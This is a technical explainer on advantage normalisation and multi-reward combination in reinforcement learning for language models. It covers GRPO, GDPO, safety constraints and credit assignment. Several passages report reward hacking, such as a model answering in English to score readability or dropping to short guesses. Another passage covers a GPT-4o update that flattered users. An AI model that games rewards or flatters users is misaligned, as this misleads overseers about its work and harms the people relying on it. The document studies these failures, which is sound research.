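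$$\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{G-k}{G\sigma} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma} = \sigma,$$

and the incorrect ones contribute $\bar s_-$ times $-\sigma$. The whole update for the prompt is therefore $\sigma$ times the contrast $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$.

A step along this contrast makes correct answers more probable and incorrect ones less probable. Without the division, every advantage is $\sigma$ times as large, so the update is $\sigma^2(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$. The identity holds for the first update on a fresh batch and leaves out the KL penalty.

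*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the version without division by the spread and named it Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by the length of each answer. Its advantages are the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows.

The identity and the table show that GRPO makes smaller updates on prompts with rare successes than on prompts with evenly split groups. This is true even though a lone success in a group of eight gets a standardised advantage of 2.65, while each correct answer in an evenly split group gets only 1.

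| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each incorrect answer | Update compared with an even split, with division | Update compared with an even split, without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 66% | 44% |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 87% | 75% |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 66% | 44% |

The single success gets a large positive advantage, while each of the seven failures gets a small negative one. The absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 5.3, compared with 8 for an evenly split group. Dividing by the spread raises the weight of a group with one success from 44% to 66% of an evenly split group's, so it still has less weight.

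These percentages assume that the contrast has the same length in every group, as it does for the one-weight policy from the first section. In a large model, a lone success gives a noisier contrast, because $\bar s_+$ is the gradient of one answer instead of an average over several. If the gradients of all eight answers were equally long and at right angles to one another, this noise would lengthen the contrast just enough to give GRPO's update the same length for every mixed group. More of the update would then depend on accidental features of the one correct answer.

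### What each version maximises

Without the division, training maximises the average pass rate, so raising one prompt's pass rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising another's from 50% to 51%.

When groups are large, dividing rewards by their spread makes training maximise the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the pass rate on a prompt. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. An improvement from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, therefore counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%.

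Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every prompt every time, but they can rank imperfect policies differently. Suppose one policy solves two prompts 90% and 50% of the time, and another solves them 99% and 40% of the time. The first has the higher average pass rate, 70% against 69.5%, but the second scores higher on the arcsine objective, 2.16 against 2.03.

Dividing by the spread gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Liu and colleagues object to this difficulty bias. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on the Big-Math problems, prompts with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In groups of eight, the share rises less, from 14.3% to 17.0%, because many groups at these extremes have identical rewards and contribute nothing to the update.

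### Hard prompts with and without the division

The extra weight can help a policy learn prompts it rarely solves. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-weight policy and a starting pass rate drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the average pass rate on the initially hardest quarter of prompts was 99% with the division and 88% without it.

Step size could explain part of this gap. Removing the division at least halves every update, which slows progress on all prompts unless the learning rate rises. But the formulas for large groups show that hard prompts slow down more. Without the division, a prompt takes about 2.1 times as long to go from a pass rate of 30% to 50%, and 5.5 times as long to go from 1% to 50%. Doubling the learning rate would roughly remove the delay for the prompt that starts at 30%, but the one that starts at 1% would still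 take about 2.7 times as long as it does with the division.

The simulated prompts also share no parameters, so progress on one can't interfere with progress on another, as it can in a language model. Bay and Yearick leave open whether the extra weight helps a model on problems outside its training set.

Even after the division, a correct answer to a hard prompt usually gets an advantage that is too small. At a pass rate of 5%, its standardised advantage should be $\sqrt{0.95/0.05} \approx 4.4$, but no answer in a group of eight can get more than 2.65. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* proves that the division rescales this kind of error but does not remove it. Correct answers can still be undervalued at pass rates somewhat above one half.

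Results from language models are less clear. Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by standard deviation and by answer length, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using competition problems and rewards of 1 or 0. Dr. GRPO maintained accuracy and made incorrect answers much shorter. The shorter answers probably come from removing the division by length, which had weakened the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't show the effect of dividing by the standard deviation alone.

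In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B as an agent on four tasks, with eight prompts per step and 16 attempts at each. GRPO's best success rates averaged 67.5%, compared with 55.8% for Dr. GRPO. Nearly all of the difference came from FrozenLake, a game in which the agent earns 1 for crossing a slippery grid and 0 otherwise. GRPO reached 70.9% there and Dr. GRPO reached 23.2%. The two methods were within one percentage point of each other on the other three tasks.

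The FrozenLake result fits the argument that rare successes need extra weight, but it comes from a single task, and Dr. GRPO again differs from GRPO in more than one way. PPO reached 67.0% on the same game without dividing by each group's standard deviation, so that division can't be essential for learning it.

### Noise in graded rewards

With graded rewards, the division can magnify differences that have little or nothing to do with success. Wang and colleagues analyse this by treating a reward as a true value plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_\varepsilon$. For a group of $G$ answers, they prove that the squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate is on average at least

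$$\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\mathrm{Var}[r]}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2.$$

If the noise stays the same, this minimum rises as the reward variance falls. Because $\mathrm{Var}[r]$ includes the noise, the ratio is at most 1, so the minimum cannot rise without limit.

For example, suppose a reward model's scores have noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. On one prompt, the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.4, so noise accounts for 1.5% of the reward variance. On another, all the answers are equally good, so noise accounts for all of the variance. If the two prompts' gradients have similar lengths, the minimum error is the same for both without the division, but 65 times as large for the second prompt with it.

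The division does harm by giving unreliable prompts more weight in the batch. It doesn't make the update from any one prompt less reliable, because it multiplies that prompt's signal and noise by the same factor.

An exact check has no noise of this kind, so the minimum is zero. But if a check wrongly fails 5% of correct answers, a policy that always solves a prompt will still get at least one failure in about a third of its groups of eight. When a group has exactly one failure, dividing by the spread changes the wrongly failed answer's advantage from −0.88 to −2.65.

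A small difference in reward can also be accurate but unimportant. In Sokoban, one of the four tasks, the agent pushes boxes onto targets. Solving the puzzle earns 10 points, each box on a target earns 1, and each move subtracts 0.1. Suppose no attempt in a group places a box, and half of the attempts make nine moves while the rest make ten. They score −0.9 and −1.0, which become advantages of +1 and −1. A group in which half of the attempts solve the puzzle gets about the same advantages, although the rewards differ by around 11 points. The policy then learns to fail in fewer moves about as strongly as it learns to solve the puzzle.

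Wang and colleagues also tried keeping only the prompts with the highest reward variance at each step. On Sokoban, this raised GRPO's success rate from 12.1% to 21.1% but slightly lowered Dr. GRPO's, from 12.1% to 11.7%. These results are consistent with the division giving low-variance prompts too much weight. But PPO's success rate rose even more, from 12.9% to 28.9%, so such prompts must also do harm in other ways. Wang and colleagues' main explanation is that the KL penalty and the entropy bonus dominate the update when the reward signal is weak.

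### When most rewards in a batch are the same

Dividing by a batch's standard deviation avoids the difficulty bias, but it fails when nearly every answer in the batch gets the same reward. If 98% of the answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.14. With the batch average as the baseline, each wrong answer then gets an advantage of −7.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with and without dividing rewards by the batch's standard deviation. In both cases, they subtracted the batch average from the rewards. Each batch contained eight answers to each of 128 prompts. On 5,000 easy problems, the rewards soon became almost identical, and training was more stable and the models more accurate without the division. On 5,000 harder problems, the rewards stayed varied, and the division made little difference.

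This experiment is evidence against using a very small divisor, whether it comes from a batch or a group. It doesn't test the difficulty bias, because a batch-wide divisor is the same for every prompt.

Liu, Liu and colleagues addressed that question more directly in a further experiment. They used the group average as the baseline in every run and compared dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the batch's. Dividing by the batch's worked clearly better on both model sizes. They attribute this to smaller updates, since the batch's standard deviation also includes differences between prompts and is therefore often larger. But the batch divisor also leaves the relative weights of the prompts as they are in Dr. GRPO, so the improvement could come from the smaller updates, the different weights, or both.

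### A divisor that never falls below 1

DreamerV3, the agent that introduced the symlog predictions described earlier, avoids small divisors altogether. It learns a model of its environment and practises on imagined attempts. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, wanted one group of settings to work for both Atari games and robots, whose rewards differ greatly in size. They scale each advantage as follows:

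$$\frac{R_t - v_t}{\max(1, S)}$$

Here $R_t$ is the return, the total future reward with later rewards discounted, and $v_t$ is the agent's predicted value. $S$ is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in a batch, smoothed over time.

This division shrinks large returns without enlarging small ones. If the returns range from 0 to 500, an advantage of 100 becomes 0.2. If they range from 0 to 0.002, the divisor stays at 1, so an advantage of 0.001 is unchanged.

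Hafner and colleagues use percentiles because a few exceptional returns would stretch the full range and shrink the other advantages too much. They include the minimum of 1 to handle sparse rewards. Before an agent finds its first reward, nearly all returns are the same, and the remaining differences are mostly errors in its predictions. Dividing by a tiny spread would magnify these errors until they outweighed the agent's entropy bonus, which keeps it trying different actions.

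With these settings, DreamerV3 did well on more than 150 tasks and learned without human examples to find diamonds in Minecraft, where rewards are sparse. Many other parts of the agent contributed to that result. Adkins and colleagues tested the scaling separately in PPO, with and without the minimum. Both versions raised the score PPO reached after tuning, but they increased its dependence on tuning by more. The tests used simulated robots, which usually receive a reward at every step, so they did not cover the sparse rewards that the minimum is meant for.

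The minimum causes a problem when small returns reflect real differences between actions. DreamerV3's entropy bonus has a fixed weight of 0.0003 and works like a KL penalty that pulls the policy towards choosing all actions equally often. For a single choice between two actions, the best policy under this bonus has odds of $e^{d/0.0003}$ in favour of the better one, where $d$ is the difference in their returns after scaling. It picks the better action 97% of the time when the difference is 0.001, but only 58% of the time when the difference is 0.0001, however long training continues. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 would solve the problem, so designers have to choose units in which the returns that matter are not far below 1.

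The percentile range can also miss a rare success. If only 1% of returns are high, the 95th percentile stays low and the divisor may remain at 1. A success worth 1 then keeps its full size, as intended, but so does one worth 1,000, which could produce a very large update.

A minimum divisor would have similar effects in GRPO. With a minimum of 0.1, scores of 0.501 and 0.499 would give advantages of ±0.01, while 0.9 and 0.1 would still give ±1. Advantages from right-or-wrong rewards in groups of eight would not change, since the standard deviation is either 0 or at least 0.33, so hard prompts would keep their extra weight. But the minimum would also suppress small differences that are correct, such as those from Razin and colleagues' accurate reward model.

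## Adding several rewards together

An answer may need to be correct, short, well formatted and safe, and developers often give each quality its own reward. GRPO needs a single number per answer, so the usual approach is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K$$

A reward with a large weight can have almost no effect on an update if the sampled answers all score about the same on it, because the update depends on differences between their scores. The weights may therefore fail to express the intended priorities.

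### Weight and spread

Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of reward $k$ within a group, $\sigma_R$ that of the total, and $Z_k$ the standardised advantage an answer would get from reward $k$ alone. GRPO's advantage for the sum is then

$$A = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\,Z_k.$$

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to define a reward's effective weight as its chosen weight times its spread, divided by the spread of the total.

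Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while safety has a weight of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.02 because nearly all the answers are equally safe. If the two are uncorrelated, their effective weights are 1.00 and 0.08, so safety has about a twelfth of the influence of helpfulness despite having twice the chosen weight.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. In one model, readability scores varied more than accuracy scores throughout training. The clearest failure was in another model, Llama-3.2-3B, where GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, which earned 0.99 for readability. Standardising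 each reward before adding them raised both scores slightly. GPT-4o-mini then preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% after ordinary GRPO.

### Normalising each reward first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that standardising the sum also hides how many rewards an answer earned. For example, suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two answers per group. If the first answer earns neither reward, the second gets the same standardised score whether it earns one or both.

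| Method | Advantages when the totals are 0 and 1 | Advantages when the totals are 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add, then standardise (GRPO) | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| Add, then subtract the mean only | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| Standardise each reward, then add (GDPO) | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |

The paper's figures are 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2 because its software divides by one less than the group size when it computes the variance. GDPO standardises each reward, multiplies it by its weight, adds the results, and then standardises the sums across the batch.

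Normalising each reward separately does not always recover the differences between answers that are lost when rewards are added. In a second example from Liu and colleagues, three answers earn 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so every total is 1. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages would all be zero here, not non-zero as Liu and colleagues write, because the second reward is always one minus the first and the two standardised advantages cancel exactly.

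Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools. Over five runs, the models trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy on a standard tool-calling test and formatted 80.7% of their answers correctly, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for those trained with GRPO. Training with GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation gave 29.3% accuracy, but no answers were in the right format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without rescaling, correctness probably outweighed format.

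They also trained three models on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on AIME fell from 55.4% before training to 50.2% after GRPO and 53.1% after GDPO. Both methods cut the share of overlong answers from 85.6% to about 2% or less.

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) repeated both comparisons in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*. GDPO again did better on tool calling. On mathematics, GRPO was 0.8 to 1.4 points more accurate after 50 steps on all three models, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers. The advantage of separate normalisation therefore depends on the task and on how long training runs.

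### When one reward is easier to earn

In the mathematics runs, both methods reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Liu and colleagues tried to protect correctness on the 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, but this changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25, so weights have some effect, but much less than their size suggests.

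Part of the reason is that GRPO can cancel a weight completely. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are wrong and two are short. If brevity has a weight of 0.1, the totals are 0.1, 0.1 and six zeros. After standardisation, the short answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same values that two correct answers and six wrong ones would get. A weight of 0.001 would give the same result. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, conclude that no small weight is safe when the training set contains hard prompts. GDPO avoids this particular problem because it applies the weights after dividing by the standard deviation.

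The objective can also favour the easier reward. Suppose a bare guess is always short but never right, while a full solution is always long and right 90% of the time. If correctness and brevity each have a weight of 1, the guess earns 1 and the solution averages 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, the solution earns more on average on any prompt where its pass rate is above one in nine, and the guess earns more on harder prompts. Li and colleagues prove that, for a simplified policy with three possible actions, treating the two rewards equally drives training to the easier one from any starting point.

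They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B by adding a reward for answers under 200 tokens to the reward for correctness. When trained on correctness alone, the model solved 48.1% of test problems at least once in four tries. When the two rewards had equal weight, it solved 13.8%, about the same as before training, and its answers averaged nine tokens. With a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on length, it solved 20.2%.

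Another test imitated a flawed grader by giving the second reward to any negative final answer. With the 0.9 and 0.1 weights, Qwen3-4B stayed close to its correctness-only result, but Qwen3-1.7B gave negative answers almost every time and solved only 4.0% of the problems. A weight that works for one model therefore may not work for another.

### Paying the easy reward only after the hard one

A more dependable remedy is to make the easy reward conditional on the harder one. Liu and colleagues changed the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it. With GDPO, this change raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its level before training, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the number of overlong answers, as expected.

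Li and colleagues use a similar rule. In their experiments, it gives a reward of 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a long correct one and 1 for a short correct one. With the 200-token target, Qwen3-4B trained with this rule solved 58.1% of problems within four tries, compared with 63.4% when trained on correctness alone and 22.0% when trained on the plain sum. Its answers averaged 175 tokens with the rule and 310 with correctness alone.

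A correct answer needs to receive some reward for correctness alone. When Li and colleagues rewarded only answers that were both correct and short, the same model's score fell to 21.9%. Most of its correct answers were at first too long to be rewarded, so lucky guesses were probably the easiest way to get reward.

This remedy also requires knowing which reward to protect. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and protect the one that changes the policy least, because they expect shortcuts to produce large changes. In every case, that reward was correctness, but they warn that a small change does not guarantee that a reward matches what developers want.

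A condition that scales down the total reward can backfire when some rewards are negative. Suppose a robot earns 1 for its task and loses 3 for wasted energy, for a total of −2. If breaking a speed limit halves the total, speeding raises it to −1. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes this problem and avoids it by making every reward zero or positive.

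### Rewards that move together

Conditional rewards rise and fall together, since each is zero whenever the answer is wrong. Olaleye, Meribe and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, argue that this distorts the weights in GDPO. If two rewards always agree and have weights of 1 and 0.5, they act as one reward with a weight of 1.5. In general, if $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between rewards $j$ and $k$, the covariance between the summed advantage and reward $k$'s own standardised advantage is

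$$w_k + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j\,\rho_{jk}.$$

Whether to correct for overlap between rewards depends on what the weights mean. A developer who wants to maximize the weighted sum of the original rewards needs no correction, because the overlap is part of that sum. A correction makes sense if a weight of 0.3 on format should apply only to the part of the format reward that doesn't overlap with the correctness reward.

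They also object that GDPO changes the objective even when the rewards are unrelated. On each prompt, it replaces the weight $w_k$ with $w_k/\sigma_k$, so a reward that barely varies across that prompt's answers counts for more. In their tool-calling runs, answers that met the accuracy condition had length rewards between 0.61 and about 0.76. When all four answers in a group met the condition, GDPO scaled these small differences up to a standard deviation of 1, as GRPO does with a single reward.

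Their method, WAS-PO, transforms the standardised rewards so that they are uncorrelated and then applies the weights. This can reverse a reward. For two rewards with weights $a > b$, the lighter one gets a negative weight whenever

$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}.$$

Decorrelating rewards before adding them can turn a positive weight into a negative one. Suppose two standardised rewards are multiplied by the inverse square root of their correlation matrix, and the results are added with weights of 1 and 0.3. The second reward's weight in the total becomes negative when the correlation between the two rewards exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights on the two standardised rewards are 2.94 and −2.01, so raising the second reward while the first stays fixed lowers the total.

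Olaleye and colleagues saw this on grade-school mathematics. They rewarded correct answers and gave an extra reward to correct answers in a set format, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. The highest advantages went to correct answers without the format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising.

On tool calling with three rewards, WAS-PO raised the weighted training reward 3.8% above GDPO's, with a gain in all seven pairs of runs. On new prompts, accuracy was 0.438 for WAS-PO and 0.446 for GDPO, a difference within the noise. With four rewards, the training gain was 3.9%, but accuracy on new prompts was about 0.03 lower in the two runs tested. Ordinary GRPO matched or beat GDPO on new prompts with two and with four rewards. WAS-PO also normalises over the whole batch instead of within each group, so it is unclear which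 change raised the training reward.

### Rewards that are nearly satisfied

Even under GDPO, a reward contributes nothing in groups where every answer gets the same value. Zheng and colleagues measure a reward's signal as the sum of its squared advantages over a batch, and show that this sum is proportional to the share of groups in which the reward varies. If correctness varies in 60% of groups and length in 15%, length supplies a quarter as much signal. Multiplying the length advantages by $\sqrt{60/15} = 2$ makes the two signals equal. Their method recalculates this factor for every batch and caps it at 5.

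This mainly made training faster. On DeepSeek-R1-7B, 99% of training answers met the length limit after 50 to 56 steps, compared with 142 for GDPO. A fixed factor of 5 also enforced the limit but lowered accuracy more.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does nearly the reverse. It multiplies each reward's weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is how close the average reward is to its maximum, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the effect. When 95% of answers meet a length limit and $\gamma$ is 1, the weight on length falls to a twentieth of its original value. The method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run per setting.

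The two methods give different weight to the last few failures. A few overlong answers may be acceptable if more answers are correct as a result, but for a safety reward the last few failures could be the dangerous ones.

### Safety as one term among several

Nearly every answer may already satisfy a safety reward. In most groups, every answer then gets the same safety reward, and only the task rewards shape the update. When a group does contain a violation, a fixed penalty may be too small. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and the best safe answer scores 0.4. A penalty of 0.5 lowers the dangerous answer's score to 0.5, so training still favours it. The penalty has to exceed the most reward that a violation can gain, which developers seldom know in advance. *SafeDojo* (2026) makes the same objection to fixed penalties in robot training.

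A constraint sets a limit on violations instead of a price. Training maximises the task reward while keeping the violation rate $c$ at or below a limit $d$. The usual method, called Lagrangian, adjusts the penalty $\lambda$ after each batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(c-d)\big)$$

The penalty grows while violations exceed the limit and shrinks when they fall below it, at a rate set by the constant $\eta$. Girgis and colleagues show that GRPO interferes with this if it standardises the summed reward, because changing one penalty changes $\sigma_R$ and therefore the effective weight of every other term. They therefore standardise the task reward and each violation separately.

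They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to plan driving routes. The constraints were to avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each 99% of the time. These are the results on real scenes:

| Training method | Overall score | Stayed on drivable area | Progress along the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.651 | 78.9% | 0.836 |
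| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.445 | 62.5% | 0.968 |
| Tuned weights, separate normalisation | 0.623 | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| Any violation sets the reward to zero | 0.612 | 80.0% | 0.944 |
| Constraints, standardised sum | 0.743 | 88.7% | 0.868 |
| Constraints, separate normalisation | 0.774 | 92.8% | 0.796 |

When the rewards had equal weights, the car got further but left the road more often than before training. Setting the reward to zero after any violation also worked poorly. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to lost information, since every attempt with a violation then scores the same. Constraints did best overall, but the car made less progress and still missed the 99% target for staying on the drivable area.

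Other designs avoid an adjustable penalty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies a fixed penalty to the amount by which a batch's estimated safety cost exceeds a limit. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), Song, Wu and colleagues removed safety from the sum of rewards. They trained a model to talk with simulated dementia patients and replaced the advantage of any conversation containing a violation with a fixed negative number, so good performance elsewhere in the conversation could not offset the violation.

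Adding this veto to GDPO reduced violations from 7.6% of conversations to 2.8%, while the care-quality score fell from 0.74 to 0.72. With two further changes to the rewards, violations fell to 2.1% and quality rose to 0.82. Song and colleagues state that a violating conversation always ranks below every safe one, but that holds only if the fixed number is low enough, because their five other rewards can give a safe conversation an advantage as low as −5. Like a penalty, the veto has no effect on violations that never appear in the samples.

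### An added reward that weakened another

Adding a reward can weaken an existing safeguard even if the safeguard's weight stays the same. If the existing total reward has a standard deviation of 1, adding an uncorrelated reward with the same standard deviation raises the total's standard deviation, $\sigma_R$, to 1.41 and cuts the effective weight of every existing reward by 29%.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a possible case of this. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward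 signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI did not give the weights or explain how it combined the rewards, so its account doesn't show whether the spread of the new reward caused the problem. Automated evaluations and trials with a small number of users looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model felt slightly off.

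### A narrow reward that spread

A reward can also affect prompts it was never meant for, because all prompts train the same weights. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" to this cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before. "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other responses.

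OpenAI trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful language. In an audit, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets. The signal was narrow, but OpenAI describes the rewards for creature metaphors as "particularly high".

Training applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. OpenAI also found many examples of the habit in data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Some fine-tuning data comes from a model's own earlier outputs, so fine-tuning can train the model to imitate a habit that one reward encouraged.

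OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

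## Assigning credit within a long episode

A coding agent may take a hundred actions before a test suite returns a single pass or fail. Even if that reward is perfectly accurate, it doesn't show which actions mattered. Credit assignment is the attempt to identify them.

### Credit as a difference

An action's credit is the expected outcome after that action minus the expected outcome after an alternative from the same point:

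$$\text{credit}(a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a']$$

Here $s$ is the situation before the action and $a'$ is the alternative. If the alternative is sampled from the policy, the second term is the value of the situation, $V(s)$, and the credit equals the advantage. Suppose an agent fixes a bug 60% of the time after opening a certain file, and 40% of the time on average over all the files it might open. Opening that file then gets a credit of +0.2, even in a run that later fails.

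An action can seem sensible but deserve no credit. For example, rereading the instructions may make no difference to whether the agent fixes the bug. An action can also be correlated with success without causing it. Runs in which the agent writes "all tests pass" probably succeed more often than others, but training the agent to write that sentence would not help it fix bugs.

Records of past runs may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang (2026) proves this with a small example in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models. An agent chooses between tool 0 and tool 1, and a hidden bit of the environment always happens to match its choice. The text before the choice is always the same, and every run succeeds. If tool 1 always works and tool 0 works only when the bit is 0, tool 1 has a credit of +0.5 relative to tool 0. If instead tool 0 always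 works and tool 1 works only when the bit is 1, the credit is −0.5. The logs are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them does not help.

Developers could find out whether the choice of tool affected the result by restoring the situation before the action and trying both tools. This is fairly easy for a mathematical answer, because the model can continue from any point in the text. An agent's situation also includes files, databases and web pages, which developers can't always restore.

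### Discounting

Classical reinforcement learning usually discounts delayed rewards, multiplying them by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. This keeps the total reward finite in tasks that never end and reduces the noise from distant events. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives 1,000 steps after an action counts as only $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$, so early actions get almost no signal from late rewards.

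*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) notes that language-model training commonly sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1. An answer ends and usually receives a single reward, so its total reward is finite without discounting. Discounting would also favour short answers. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, a reward of 1 for a correct answer is worth 0.37 at the start if the answer has 10,000 tokens and 0.90 if it has 1,000. A 1,000-token guess that is right 45% of the time would then have a higher expected value than a 10,000-token derivation that is always right.

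### Value estimates and the bias–variance trade-off

Without discounting, the policy still needs some way to tell good steps from bad ones. PPO's value function estimates the chance of success at each point, and changes in that estimate suggest which steps mattered. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these changes:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

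This version uses $\gamma = 1$. The reward $r_t$ is zero before the last step, and the value is zero after it. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight later changes get.

Suppose a four-step answer ends with a reward of 1. The estimated chance of success is 0.5 before the first step, 0.5 before the second, 0.2 before the third and 0.8 before the fourth.

| Step | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
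|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.025 | +0.5 |
| 2 (a mistake) | −0.3 | +0.05 | +0.5 |
| 3 (a correction) | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| 4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the mistake gets a negative advantage, but only because the value function's estimate drops after it. If the estimates are wrong, the advantages are biased. With $\lambda = 1$, each advantage is the final reward minus the estimate at that point. This is right on average even when the estimates are poor, but it is noisier because everything that happens later affects it. In this answer, the mistake gets a positive advantage with $\lambda = 1$, so training reinforces it.

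A fixed $\lambda$ below 1 brings back the problem with discounting. At 0.99, the change in value at the end of an answer has a weight of only 0.00004 in the advantage of a token 1,000 places earlier. Some recent systems therefore set $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha L)$ for an answer of $L$ tokens, which gives the final change a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ in the first token's advantage, however long the answer is. Qi and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.4$, which makes this weight about 8%. In their small-scale test, the model fitted the training problems fastest with a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99, but its accuracy on new problems soon fell. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 avoided the fall but slowed learning, and the length-dependent setting was the best compromise.

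### The same advantage for every token

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a run fails after dozens of good tool calls and one wrong one, training makes all of those calls less likely.

Giving every token in a run the same advantage $A$ does not bias the gradient. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$, the update from one run is $A\sum_t g_t$. For a token that has no influence on the reward, $A\,g_t$ averages to zero over many samples. A failed run makes its good tool calls less likely, but those calls also appear in successful runs, which make them more likely again.

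Crediting every token in an answer with the final reward adds noise to the gradient. Suppose only $k$ of an answer's $T$ tokens affect the outcome. The useful part of the gradient comes from those $k$ tokens and does not grow with $T$. Each of the other tokens adds a random term. These terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up and the noise grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. The number of answers needed to detect the useful part therefore grows in proportion to $T$. If ten tokens matter, an answer of 100,000 tokens has ten times the noise of one with 1,000 tokens, and training needs 100 times as many answers.

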